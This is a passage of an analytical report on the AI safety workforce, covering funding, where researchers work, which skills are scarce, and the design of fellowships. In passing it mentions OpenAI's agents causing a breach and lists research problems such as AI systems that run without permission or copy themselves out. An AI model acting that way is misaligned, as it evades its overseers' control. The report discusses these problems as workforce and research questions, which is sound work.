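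Dependence on AI wealth may also make safety research less independent. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which depends on Coefficient for funding, to help investigate a breach by OpenAI's own agents. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient by default donates its equity in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies it backs to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in firms its policy work might affect.

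Another of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That is reasonable if shares fall because progress has slowed. But they could also fall because cheaper competitors took the leading companies' customers, or because a government shut down one of those companies in favour of a rival. AI would then keep advancing while the donors who pay for safety research had much less to give.

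## Which countries, cities and employers hold the expertise

Many of the largest specialist AI safety organisations have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, so most of the job losses would probably be there if AI shares crashed and donors stopped giving. People who publish AI safety papers are much more widely spread, and Chinese researchers publish more than Americans on machine-learning security.

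### Countries

ETO has released three sets of country figures for AI safety research. A paper counts for a country if at least one author gives an affiliation there, so a joint American and Chinese paper counts for both. "Top-cited" papers are the 10% with the most citations in each year.

| Period | US | Europe | China | US, top-cited | Europe, top-cited | China, top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
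| 2017–2022 | 40% | 19% | 12% | 58% | 15% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 18% | 12% | 44% | 17% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | not given | 12% | 30% | not given | 16% |

Much of the apparent halving of the American share probably comes from changes in the data. ETO's figures for 2018–2023 imply about 13,500 American papers, but ETO lists only 11,829 for 2019–2024. The number should have gone up, because the later period replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

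ETO revised its affiliation data before the latest release. Papers with no recorded affiliation may also affect the country figures, because they count towards the world total but not towards any country. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) reports that OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources, has been recording fewer affiliations, probably because publishers supply too little affiliation data.

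The latest figures still show China catching up with the US, with its output growing by 365% between 2019 and 2024. If both countries grew at a steady rate, US output rose from about 1,500 papers in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, and China's rose from about 460 to 2,100. Chinese papers are about as likely as American ones to be top-cited (13.5% against 13.9%), so China has a smaller share of top-cited papers mostly because it publishes fewer papers. Singapore has a higher rate than either country, with at least 18% of its papers top-cited (165 out of fewer than 931).

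### Which countries specialise in safety

The US and China publish so much AI research that either would produce many safety papers without any special interest in the subject. The location quotient takes this into account:

LQ = (country's share of AI safety papers) / (country's share of all AI papers)

A quotient above 1 means that the country specialises in safety. For 2019–2024, the US had 21% of safety papers and 14% of AI papers, so its quotient is 21/14 = 1.5. China's is 12/25, or about 0.5. In the 2017–2022 figures from ETO's *The state of global AI research*, the US had 18% of AI papers and China had 25%. The quotients from those figures are 2.2 for the US and about 0.5 for China.

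The next table uses ETO's counts of all AI papers to show what share of each country's AI research is about safety. The world average is about 3.1%.

| Country | AI safety papers, 2019–2024 | Share of the country's AI papers | Location quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3.4% | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 3.2% | 1.0 |
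| France | 1,159 | 2.9% | 0.9 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2.5% | 0.8 |
| Japan | 931 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| India | 2,327 | 1.2% | 0.4 |

The British figure is surprisingly low for a country with so many specialist organisations. ETO's broad definition may explain this, since it includes a lot of ordinary robustness and fairness research but excludes most policy work.

ETO counts only papers with an English title or abstract, so it leaves out papers published solely in Chinese, both on AI safety and on AI overall. This would make China's quotient too low only if Chinese researchers publish a larger share of their safety research than of their other AI research solely in Chinese.

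If ETO found 80% of China's AI papers but only 60% of its safety papers, safety's true share of Chinese AI research would be 1.5% × 0.8/0.6 = 2%, which is still below average. China would reach the average only if ETO were about twice as likely to find a Chinese AI paper as a Chinese safety paper. That seems unlikely because Toner and Acharya found no extra clusters when they searched with Chinese keywords, although their data stopped in 2021.

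Affiliations also don't indicate nationality. In ETO's example, a professor moves from Texas to Tokyo, and her old papers still count for the US while her new ones count for Japan, wherever she was born. The figures therefore show where people did the research, which is what an employer or a government usually needs to know, but not where they grew up or trained.

### The leading country depends on the topic

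China leads in machine-learning security. ETO counts 8,984 Chinese papers on the subject for 2019–2024 (27% of the total) and 6,064 American ones (18%). China also has 32% of the top-cited papers, compared with 26% for the United States. Nine of the ten most prolific institutions are Chinese, and the tenth is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Chinese output roughly doubled over the period, while American output fell by 9%.

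China's location quotient for machine-learning security is only about 1.1, compared with about 1.3 for the United States, so China's lead comes mainly from the size of its AI research. Computer vision may partly explain China's strength, because much of the work on adversarial examples used image classifiers, and ETO found that Chinese researchers focus more on vision than Americans do.

China has 2,212 more papers on machine-learning security than on AI safety, so ETO must classify many of the security papers as something other than safety. Counting them all as safety research would make China's AI safety figure much higher.

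The United States leads China by much more in research on bias in AI than in AI safety as a whole. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 389 papers on bias with American authors and 60 with Chinese authors, a ratio of 6.5 to 1. The ratio is 1.7 to 1 for AI safety as a whole and 0.7 to 1 for machine-learning security.

*Whose fairness?* counted authors as well as papers, and the country in second place depends on which count is used. China had 241 authors and the UK had 183, but British authors appeared on 79 papers and Chinese authors on 60. A country whose researchers work in large teams looks stronger in a count of authors than in a count of papers.

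### Cities

ETO's list of the most prolific institutions gives a rough idea of which cities produce the most AI safety papers, though ETO does not publish figures by city. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has the most papers, with 646. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both headquartered in Beijing, have 588 and 494. In the Bay Area, Stanford has 445 and Berkeley has 412. Together, the two Beijing institutions have more papers than the two Bay Area universities, though the Academy also has institutes in other cities and some papers count twice.

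The most detailed public headcount of specialist organisations, from September 2025, lists 70 technical AI safety organisations and research groups with an estimated 645 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in total. Two people working half time count as one FTE. The 14 largest entries account for 55% of the FTEs, so their headquarters give a rough picture of where the jobs are.

| Place | Organisations and groups | FTEs | Share of the 14 |
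|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Anthropic, METR, Goodfire, MATS, Stanford Center for AI Safety, Constellation, FAR.AI, OpenAI, Transluce | 203 | 57% |
| London | UK AISI, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research | 99 | 28% |
| Elsewhere or remote | Apart Research, David Krueger's research group | 55 | 15% |

Headquarters are an imperfect guide to where people work, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have staff in California and London. The headcount probably also overstates the share of staff in places where organisations describe their work in English as "AI safety". Even so, the difference from the paper counts is too large to dismiss. University research on robustness and fairness happens wherever there are big computer science departments, but jobs at organisations dedicated to AI safety are mostly in two places.

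### Why experts gather in the same places

Employers draw other employers to the same area. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so it made sense for them to start the company nearby. People who take a job in the Bay Area know that other employers there do similar work if the first one fails or disappoints. California courts also won't enforce most noncompete agreements, so people can more easily take what they know to another company.

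Access to models is another reason expertise concentrates, because some experiments, such as the laboratory trial of biological risk, usually need the developer's cooperation. An outside group can arrange access from anywhere, but this may be easier if it already knows people at the developer.

Immigration rules can keep people in a cluster. A foreign researcher often needs an employer to sponsor a visa, and may not be able to start an independent project or move to a small nonprofit that has never sponsored anyone.

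Funding rules also affect where expertise develops. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) explains that a foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner before it can fund activities there. The American donors who fund many safety organisations therefore can't easily create similar ones in Beijing or Shanghai. Nick Corvino, who writes about Chinese AI, says independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

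Informal exchange is the hardest reason to test. People who live near each other may collaborate because they met by chance, or they may have moved to the same city to work on the same thing. A good test would study researchers who were brought together by something other than their own choices.

Two studies outside AI examined whether physical proximity leads researchers to collaborate. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau et al., 2017) randomly assigned researchers at Harvard Medical School to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Being in the same session made two researchers 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) studied a Paris campus where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move. Laboratories that became neighbours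 were more likely to work together.

These are good reasons to think that meeting people causes some collaboration. They don't show that a researcher must live in Berkeley, because everyone in the Harvard experiment already worked for the same institution. Working near each other hadn't been enough to introduce them, and a single organised meeting helped. Machine-learning researchers can also share code and models over the internet, so distance may be less of an obstacle for them than for laboratory scientists.

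Visits can provide some of the same contact, though they give people much less chance to hear informally about failed experiments. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026.

### Employers

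The September 2025 headcount put the whole field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and publications.

The five largest technical entries were UK AISI (50 full-time equivalents, or FTEs), Anthropic (40), Apart Research (40), METR (31) and Google DeepMind (30). METR evaluates what AI systems can do, and Apart Research runs research programmes and hackathons. Together, the five have 191 of the 645 FTEs, or 30%.

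Sorting all 70 entries by type gives a more surprising result. The entries add up to 649, slightly more than the stated total.

| Type of employer | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, start-ups and independent researchers | 362 | 56% |
| Universities | 146 | 22% |
| Large AI developers | 90 | 14% |
| Governments | 51 | 8% |

By this count, employers are much less concentrated than funders. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index for technical staff is 0.03, the same as if about 33 employers had equal numbers of staff, whereas the index for philanthropic money was 0.54 in 2025. But many of these employers depend on the same few donors, so their jobs are less independent than the index suggests.

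The category "AI security" accounts for 21 of the 645 FTEs, or 3%. Its five organisations include Gray Swan, which tests models against attack, and Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems. People who protect a developer's data centres and model weights hardly appear in the headcount, probably because their employers classify them as ordinary security staff.

### What the headcount gets wrong

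Apart Research appears twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, a mistake the compiler acknowledged. The top five organizations have about 30% of the total whichever row is correct.

The people missing from the headcount matter more. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that it covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. A professor who works full time on robustness may therefore not appear. The researcher also estimated that the Center had 18 technical FTEs, while the table lists 10.

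The technical list includes only one Chinese group, a ten-person team at Peking University. According to EconoTimes, Concordia AI's 2026 report on China lists 28 key research groups working on the safety of advanced AI, 20 of them at universities. An earlier review of developments since October 2023 identified only 11 with high confidence. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. The Shanghai AI Lab, which isn't on the technical list, had contributed to roughly one in ten.

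China's policy organisations are better represented. The non-technical list includes the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the association launched in February 2025 as China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the US and elsewhere. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had a new safety department.

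The figures for the leading AI companies also look too low. The headcount lists 85 technical FTEs across Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One commenter thought DeepMind's team alone had passed 40. The compiler replied that the estimates came partly from the companies' published research agendas and could miss staff who work on safety only some of the time.

If the three companies had 300 people instead of 85, and every other entry stayed the same, their share of technical staff would rise from 13% to 35%.

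Some non-technical entries may be too high. The table lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically about governing very powerful AI. The largest non-technical entry is the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs, but the office also enforces general AI regulation.

The growth rate is less reliable than the totals. The compiler fitted a curve that gives 21% a year for technical staff, but assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower than it was. The same compiler had estimated 300 technical FTEs for 2022, and an increase to 600 in three years is 26% a year. Some of that increase comes from adding organisations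 that the earlier list had missed.

At 21% annual growth, 600 FTEs in September 2025 would have become about 760 by December 2026. This is probably too low. Coefficient Giving expected to more than double its spending in 2026, and one commenter argued from past revisions that the 2025 figure was an undercount by 50–100%. The total could easily be above 1,000, but confirming that would require a new headcount.

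### How expertise is divided in the US

The American government employs few of the experts it would need in an AI emergency. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) interviewed people in government, companies, universities and nonprofits for *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). It found small teams at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), DARPA and the national laboratories, but most of the expertise was outside government.

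LawAI defines AI security talent as people with the technical skill to identify, reduce and respond to AI risks that threaten national security. Those risks include accidents, such as a misaligned model, as well as attacks, so the definition covers far more people than the 21 in the headcount's security category.

| Sector | Examples LawAI gives | Main obstacle to borrowing staff in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
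| AI companies | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security | Shares that create conflicts of interest; one main exchange scheme excludes for-profit companies |
| Universities and nonprofits | Redwood Research | Slow hiring and security clearances |
| Federally funded research centres | MITRE, RAND | Their own work may suffer if staff leave |
| Government | CAISI, DARPA, the national laboratories | Teams are small and already overstretched |

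LawAI's interviews are good evidence of where government officials and outside experts think the skills are. The interviews don't provide a headcount, so "hundreds" at the leading companies could mean 200 or 900.

LawAI found that even the faster ways of hiring outside experts routinely take three to six months, while a response to a stolen model or an AI-assisted cyberattack might have to start within days. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take over a year. Much of this work would require clearances that only US citizens can get, which rules out a significant portion of the AI experts in the country. Rules on past drug use may exclude others, especially from Silicon Valley.

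LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of experts who already have clearances, train together and keep their normal jobs until the government needs them. This would let the government use the existing clusters of expertise without persuading hundreds of people to leave them. But the corps would draw on companies that might be dealing with the same crisis, and LawAI acknowledges that employers may refuse to lend experts just when they are most valuable.

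The UK has instead hired more specialists permanently. UK AISI has an estimated 75 full-time-equivalent staff across technical and governance work, compared with an estimated ten at CAISI. Even if these figures are imprecise, the gap suggests that a government can build a large team if it decides to.

### Knowledge that stays inside companies

Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the most important employers, but neither is among the ten companies with the most AI safety papers in ETO's count. Those ten include Google with 363 papers, Microsoft with 326 and the German engineering company Bosch with 93. Baidu is tenth with 76, so Anthropic and OpenAI must each have fewer. ETO's count may miss papers that the two companies publish on their own websites.

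Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some results from attackers and competitors. But they also keep failed experiments secret, and researchers elsewhere may spend months repeating them.

Unpublished skills spread mainly when people work together or change jobs. A security engineer in Manchester or Mumbai can read every public paper on AI control and still not know how a leading developer monitors its own agents. The easiest way to find out is to join the company, so new experts tend to end up at the same employers as earlier ones. In the Columbia students' network, the leading labs have weak ties to other institutions, which fits this pattern.

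Secrecy also makes it harder to get an independent opinion. When a regulator wants to know whether a company's safeguards are adequate, the best-qualified people may be the company's current or former employees or its shareholders. University researchers can check the general method but not the details of a system they have never used.

Nobody outside the AI companies can tell whether they employ 85 technical safety researchers or 850. The companies could publish how many they have in each specialism without revealing how any safeguard works, and this would remove the largest uncertainty about where the expertise is.

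## Which skills are scarce and why

AI safety employers can receive far more applications than they have jobs and still struggle to find the people they need. The scarce skills are mostly ones that take years to acquire, such as judging which research is worth doing or defending a data centre against foreign spies.

### How a bottleneck works

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise output most. Suppose that every new AI safety researcher needs a place with a mentor and then a funded post. The number of new researchers each year is

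R = min(A, k·M, P)

where A is the number of suitable applicants, M is the number of mentors, k is the number of trainees each mentor can supervise in a year, and P is the number of posts. An invented field starts with 600 suitable applicants, 20 mentors who can each take three trainees, and 90 posts.

| Change | Suitable applicants | Training places | Posts | New researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
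| None | 600 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Twice as many applicants | 1,200 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| 30 more posts | 600 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 5 more mentors | 600 | 75 | 90 | 75 |
| 20 more mentors | 600 | 120 | 90 | 90 |

Doubling the number of applicants lowers the acceptance rate from 10% to 5% without adding researchers. Each extra mentor adds three researchers until there are 30 mentors, at which point the number of posts becomes the limit.

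The formula is a little too strict, because a larger pool lets mentors choose people who need less help. If each mentor could then take four trainees instead of three, the field would gain 20 researchers. Trainees can also become mentors, but this relieves the shortage slowly. If one recruit in ten becomes a mentor after four years, this year's 60 recruits will supply six mentors, who can take 18 more trainees a year.

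### What employers say they need

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they wanted. Technical organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so many organisations hire only people who can work independently from the start.

The hardest skill to find was "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions, plan projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. Employers found it hard to recognise in an application, so they put most weight on having worked with the candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher whose standards they knew. Even a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Part of the shortage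 may therefore come from employers' difficulty in identifying people who already have the skill.

In the formula, some large organisations were short of posts rather than mentors. They could have absorbed more staff, but internal headcount rules stopped them, so an extra mentor would not have helped.

Teichman also found that leading AI companies separate safety research from the work of building it into products. An engineer on the product side has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't practise this on the companies' systems, and the companies mostly fill such jobs from their existing engineering staff.

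In governance, the main gap was direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. Teichman did fewer governance interviews, so this finding is less certain.

MATS's earlier report on talent needs, from May 2024, used three categories of talent. Connectors create new research agendas, Iterators develop existing ones through experiments, and Amplifiers help teams grow by managing people and projects. In 2024, safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted Iterators more than Amplifiers, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. Iterators were still in strong demand in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

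These interviews are limited evidence because MATS chose the organisations, Teichman summarised impressions instead of counting answers, and MATS has an interest in concluding that fellowships are an important route into jobs. The reported shortage of mentors is more believable because it is an inconvenient finding for an organisation that trains junior researchers. The forecasts deserve less trust because MATS had not formally checked how accurate the 2024 forecasts were.

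Recruiting experienced people from other industries could help, but they find the move difficult. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 13 professionals from fields such as technology, law and policy, who had an average of 15 years' work experience. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Some skills that AI safety lacks may therefore be plentiful elsewhere but slow to reach it.

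### What acceptance rates can show

By one estimate, many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The rate at MATS may be higher; *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant's account, gives a figure of about 5–8%, but only from hearsay. The applicant had already spent a summer doing red-teaming research at an insurance company and had a first-author conference paper, which gives some idea of the competition.

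Low acceptance rates understate the share of applicants who get a place somewhere, because people apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people each apply to the same five fellowships, and each fellowship has 40 places, every fellowship accepts 4% of its applicants. But if the fellowships all choose different people, 20% of the applicants get a place.

Selection is much less severe once people are in a program. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, about 80% of the fellows in recent cohorts who applied for an extension received one.

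The number of graduates is more informative than the acceptance rate. The estimate that gave the 3% figure also put the number of people finishing fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, around twice the field's headcount in September 2025. Even if the field had doubled in a year, there would have been about two graduates for every new post. The true ratio is lower because some people complete more than one fellowship, but a general shortage of beginners still seems unlikely.

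Several fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so mentors are not always the limit. Either few applicants meet the standard, or reviewers with thousands of applications to read miss some who do. Those programmes might produce more researchers by improving selection than by adding mentors.

### People who know both security and machine learning

AI infrastructure security has the smallest estimated workforce of any specialism. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced the field with catastrophic risks in mind. Their work adds up to 40–60 full-time equivalents, or an average of a third to half of each person's time.

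This is not a count of everyone who understands both security and machine learning. It covers five problems:

- keeping model weights and algorithms from thieves;
- controlling who may use a model, to prevent misuse;
- verifying securely how people use computing power;
- using work done by AI systems that nobody fully trusts;
- preventing, detecting and responding to AI systems that run without permission.

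Chaver leaves out work that relies on heavy machine-learning research, which excludes much of machine-learning security. She also leaves out red-teaming and tests of models' hacking skills, because she thinks they already have a reasonable supply of money and people. She describes the investigation as relatively shallow. She listed organisations and guessed how many people at each worked on relevant projects, so her total could be considerably too low if AI companies and intelligence agencies are doing secret work.

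Her other estimates suggest that security specialists do work on AI, but usually on different problems. She estimates that 150–200 contributors work on securing critical infrastructure, 120–150 on securing code that AI writes, and 150–200 on tools such as watermarks that help people tell real material from fake. Each of these groups is at least as large as the group working on all five shortlisted problems combined.

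Employers outside AI safety wanted both AI and security skills well before chatbots became popular. Martinez and Musser (2020), in *U.S. Demand for Talent at the Intersection of AI and Cybersecurity*, used a database of American job advertisements from more than 45,000 websites. They counted an advertisement as asking for both if it listed at least one skill from each of two groups, AI and security.

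About 34,000 advertisements met that definition in 2019. Martinez and Musser write that there were only a few hundred in 2010, but the growth rate they give, about 2,700%, implies roughly 1,200. Either way, the number of these advertisements grew much faster than the number for AI skills (1,300%) or security skills (265%). They still made up only about 10% of AI advertisements and 5% of security ones.

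Most of these jobs were closer to data science than to security. Martinez and Musser compared job titles using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of jobs have the same mix of titles and 0 when they have none in common. Jobs that asked for both skills scored 0.89 when compared with AI jobs and 0.67 when compared with security jobs. The employers that advertised most often included the government contractor CACI, Deloitte and IBM, and five of the top 15 were banks or other financial companies.

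These numbers are weak evidence of how many people could protect a leading AI developer. The study counted an advertisement even if the employer would have hired someone without both skills, and it was mainly about using AI to defend ordinary computer systems. The numbers are better evidence of competition for people with both skills, who could work for a bank or a military contractor long before any AI safety organisation had a job for them.

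In *Expert Survey*, researchers rated the importance and tractability of 105 areas of AI reliability and security on a scale of 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would produce measurable progress.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
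| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Monitoring of AI agents, for comparison | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |

Six of the ten largest gaps between importance and tractability were in cybersecurity or infrastructure security. A shortage of people could explain this. At an illustrative cost of $1 million a year for each senior engineer, $10 million pays for only five for two years. But the problems may also need expensive hardware or be very hard, and the raters did not have to explain their low scores.

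The survey is also weak evidence for a shortage for other reasons. Of 515 people invited, 53 took part, and most worked in machine learning or computer science. The survey's introduction mentions a shortage of skilled researchers as background, not as a result. Among the 31 respondents who favoured work on evaluating and anticipating dangerous capabilities, five said the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. At least some experts therefore thought that qualified people existed in that area but there was too little money to pay them.

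### Why the combination is rare

Each requirement in a job description shrinks the pool of candidates, so the pool can be very small even when each skill is common. If a country has 100,000 security engineers and one in 20 has also built machine-learning systems, 5,000 people have both skills. If one in ten of those can get the necessary security clearance, 500 remain, and if one in five of those would accept the salary, there are 100 candidates. Without the clearance requirement, there would be 1,000. Real requirements overlap, so this arithmetic is only a guide.

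Security and machine-learning expertise both take a long time to acquire. Chaver most wants mid-career security engineers from AI companies, very large cloud providers or national security, and people with deep experience of the hardware and software that run machine-learning systems. Neither kind of experience comes from a textbook. An engineer learns how skilled attackers behave by defending a system they want to enter, and few organisations have one.

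AI companies and banks can usually offer salaries, and often shares, that a nonprofit or government team would struggle to match. Pay is less of an obstacle to hiring for the biggest AI developers, which can outbid most other employers, than for independent groups that try to check or improve the developers' security.

The slow clearances and citizenship rules that LawAI described further divide the pool of candidates. Experience from classified work is also hard to pass on. Someone who has defended a classified network against a foreign government may be unable to describe that work in an interview or teach it to a trainee.

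The fourth obstacle is that the two communities tend to worry about different threats. Most security professionals are paid to prevent ransomware, data leaks and regulatory breaches. AI safety researchers also worry that the model itself could be the intruder. A company can keep outsiders away from its code by giving passwords only to trusted staff, but an AI agent that writes the code needs access to do its job. Chaver thinks hardly anyone outside the AI safety community is likely to work on securing systems against out-of-control AI.

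This difference should be easier to overcome than the others, because security engineers already know how to limit the damage a dishonest employee could do. They may need a clear explanation of the new threat more than a second degree.

Employers can also hire separate security and AI specialists instead of searching for one person with every skill. Martinez and Musser point out this option, although they see advantages in people with some fluency in both fields. The two specialists need only enough shared knowledge to understand each other's warnings. The rare people with deep knowledge of both fields are most useful when making the first design decisions, because a mistake there is hard for either specialist to notice alone.

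### What the fellowships teach

If the shortage is in security and senior judgement, fellowships should be teaching those skills or recruiting people who have them. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) offers a way to check whether they are. Garg, who had been applying for AI safety research posts with little success, collected the public lists of projects and mentors from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and tagged each entry with its research themes. Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next generation should work on.

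A count of listed projects measures what mentors offer, which can differ from what employers need. A field with few security mentors will list few security projects, even if it badly needs security engineers. The shortage then persists, because newcomers train in the subjects that already have the most mentors.

Counts of projects or mentors also don't show how many people are training in each theme. SPAR's *Research Projects* listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One, on detecting signs of deception inside a model, is tagged alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so it would add one to each theme even though it trains the same few people. An entry for a MATS mentor may cover several fellows and several projects. Weighting each theme by the number of trainees would give a better comparison with job vacancies.

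Fellowships have begun to cover the scarce subjects. MATS now has seven tracks, including systems security and biosecurity. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) lists M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Anthropic Residency, which gives established technical leaders a paid research placement of six weeks to six months.

The last two programmes address a mismatch in seniority, which a count of topics would miss. A fellowship on securing model weights can cover the right subject but produce a beginner when the employer wanted someone with ten years' experience. Programmes for senior people avoid most of the delay in gaining that experience, because their participants need to learn only what is new about AI.

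### Does AI relieve the shortage?

Coding agents are reducing the engineering skill needed for AI research, and the long-standing demand for Iterators is starting to change, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Many fellowships train people to do this sort of alignment research.

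Someone had already defined all ten failures and could measure them. An agent with a reliable score can try a method, look at the result and try again. Much of AI safety has no such score, so a researcher first has to decide what would count as success.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a skill closer to research taste by having models choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points and is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

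The experts' labels may be wrong, since even people matched them only about three quarters of the time. A model could lose marks for a correct answer that the experts missed. But models that are much better at mathematics and coding have not improved on this test, so there is no good reason yet to assume that judgement will improve along with other abilities.

If AI speeds up experiments but not judgement, it can make mentors scarcer. Suppose a mentor can spend 30 hours a month checking results, at two hours each. Three trainees who each produce four results a month take up 24 of those hours. If AI agents triple the trainees' output to 36 results, the mentor can check only 15 of them, 25% more than before. Halving the time per check would let the mentor check 30. The field may therefore benefit more from tools that help people check research than from tools that produce more of it.

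Teichman's interviews suggest the same. Senior engineers got much more from coding agents than juniors did, because they noticed badly designed code and told the agent how to fix it, while juniors often accepted it. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. This could worsen the mentor shortage later, because the field's mentors have so far developed their judgement by doing that routine work.

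AI is reducing the shortage of people who can write code, run standard experiments and improve a method against a known measure. Demand for people who can choose problems, design new measures and notice misleading results is likely to grow. AI affects other shortages much less. It can't give an engineer a security clearance, for example, and officials still need time in government to earn their colleagues' trust.

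In infrastructure security, AI probably increases both the supply of expertise and the demand for it. Agents can help engineers test software and write proofs that it is safe. But an AI company that has agents do more of its research also has to control what those agents can access, and two of the five problems on Chaver's list are about that control.

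## What deliberate field-building can change

Field-building is deliberate work by funders and organisers to create or enlarge a research field. They can pay an experienced security engineer to learn about AI, introduce them to people who work on the same problem, or create a permanent job for them, but they can't shorten the ten years it takes to become an experienced security engineer. A programme that offers one of these three kinds of help often does little to provide the other two.

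### Bringing people in

A fellowship gives a newcomer a mentor, a project and an income for a few months. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), the MATS fellowship that starts in January 2027 pays $1,250 a week and provides $2,000 a week for computing. Over 12 weeks, that comes to $39,000 per fellow, not counting housing, meals and staff.

A fellowship can fail to bring in outsiders if its selectors favour people who resemble insiders. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026. For its largely experimental track, an AI model scored each applicant, with research skills counting for 50%, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then multiplied the research score by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience.

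Suppose two applicants score 80 on everything. The one with directly relevant experience totals 80, while the one from a distant field gets 0.5·(0.6·80) + 0.35·80 + 0.15·80 = 64. Relevance depends on which mentors an applicant chooses, so a security engineer who applies to a security project may lose no points, while a physicist who wants to try interpretability could lose many.

Placements for senior people aim to bring experience into the field as well as more people. They cost more because participants give up good salaries. The 6-to-24-month MATS Residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. *AI Security Fellow* describes Anthropic's four-month fellowship for security researchers and engineers, which pays $3,850 a week, or roughly $65,000 in total. The *Heron AI Security Fellowship* also lasts four months and is mostly remote so that experienced security professionals don't have to move.

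M3, the fellowship for senior security professionals, came out of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley for organisers and other generalists. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* calls M3 "a mentorless matching platform for AI security". Working without mentors would avoid one of the field's worst shortages but could leave engineers with nobody to explain threats that are new to them. M3 is too new to have placement results.

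Senior placements fail if people return to their old employers afterwards, and a shorter trial can reduce that risk. The Lateral Workshop, also from the Generator Residency, gave mid-career professionals three days in September 2026 to meet people in AI safety and find out where their skills might fit.

### Connecting people who already have the skills

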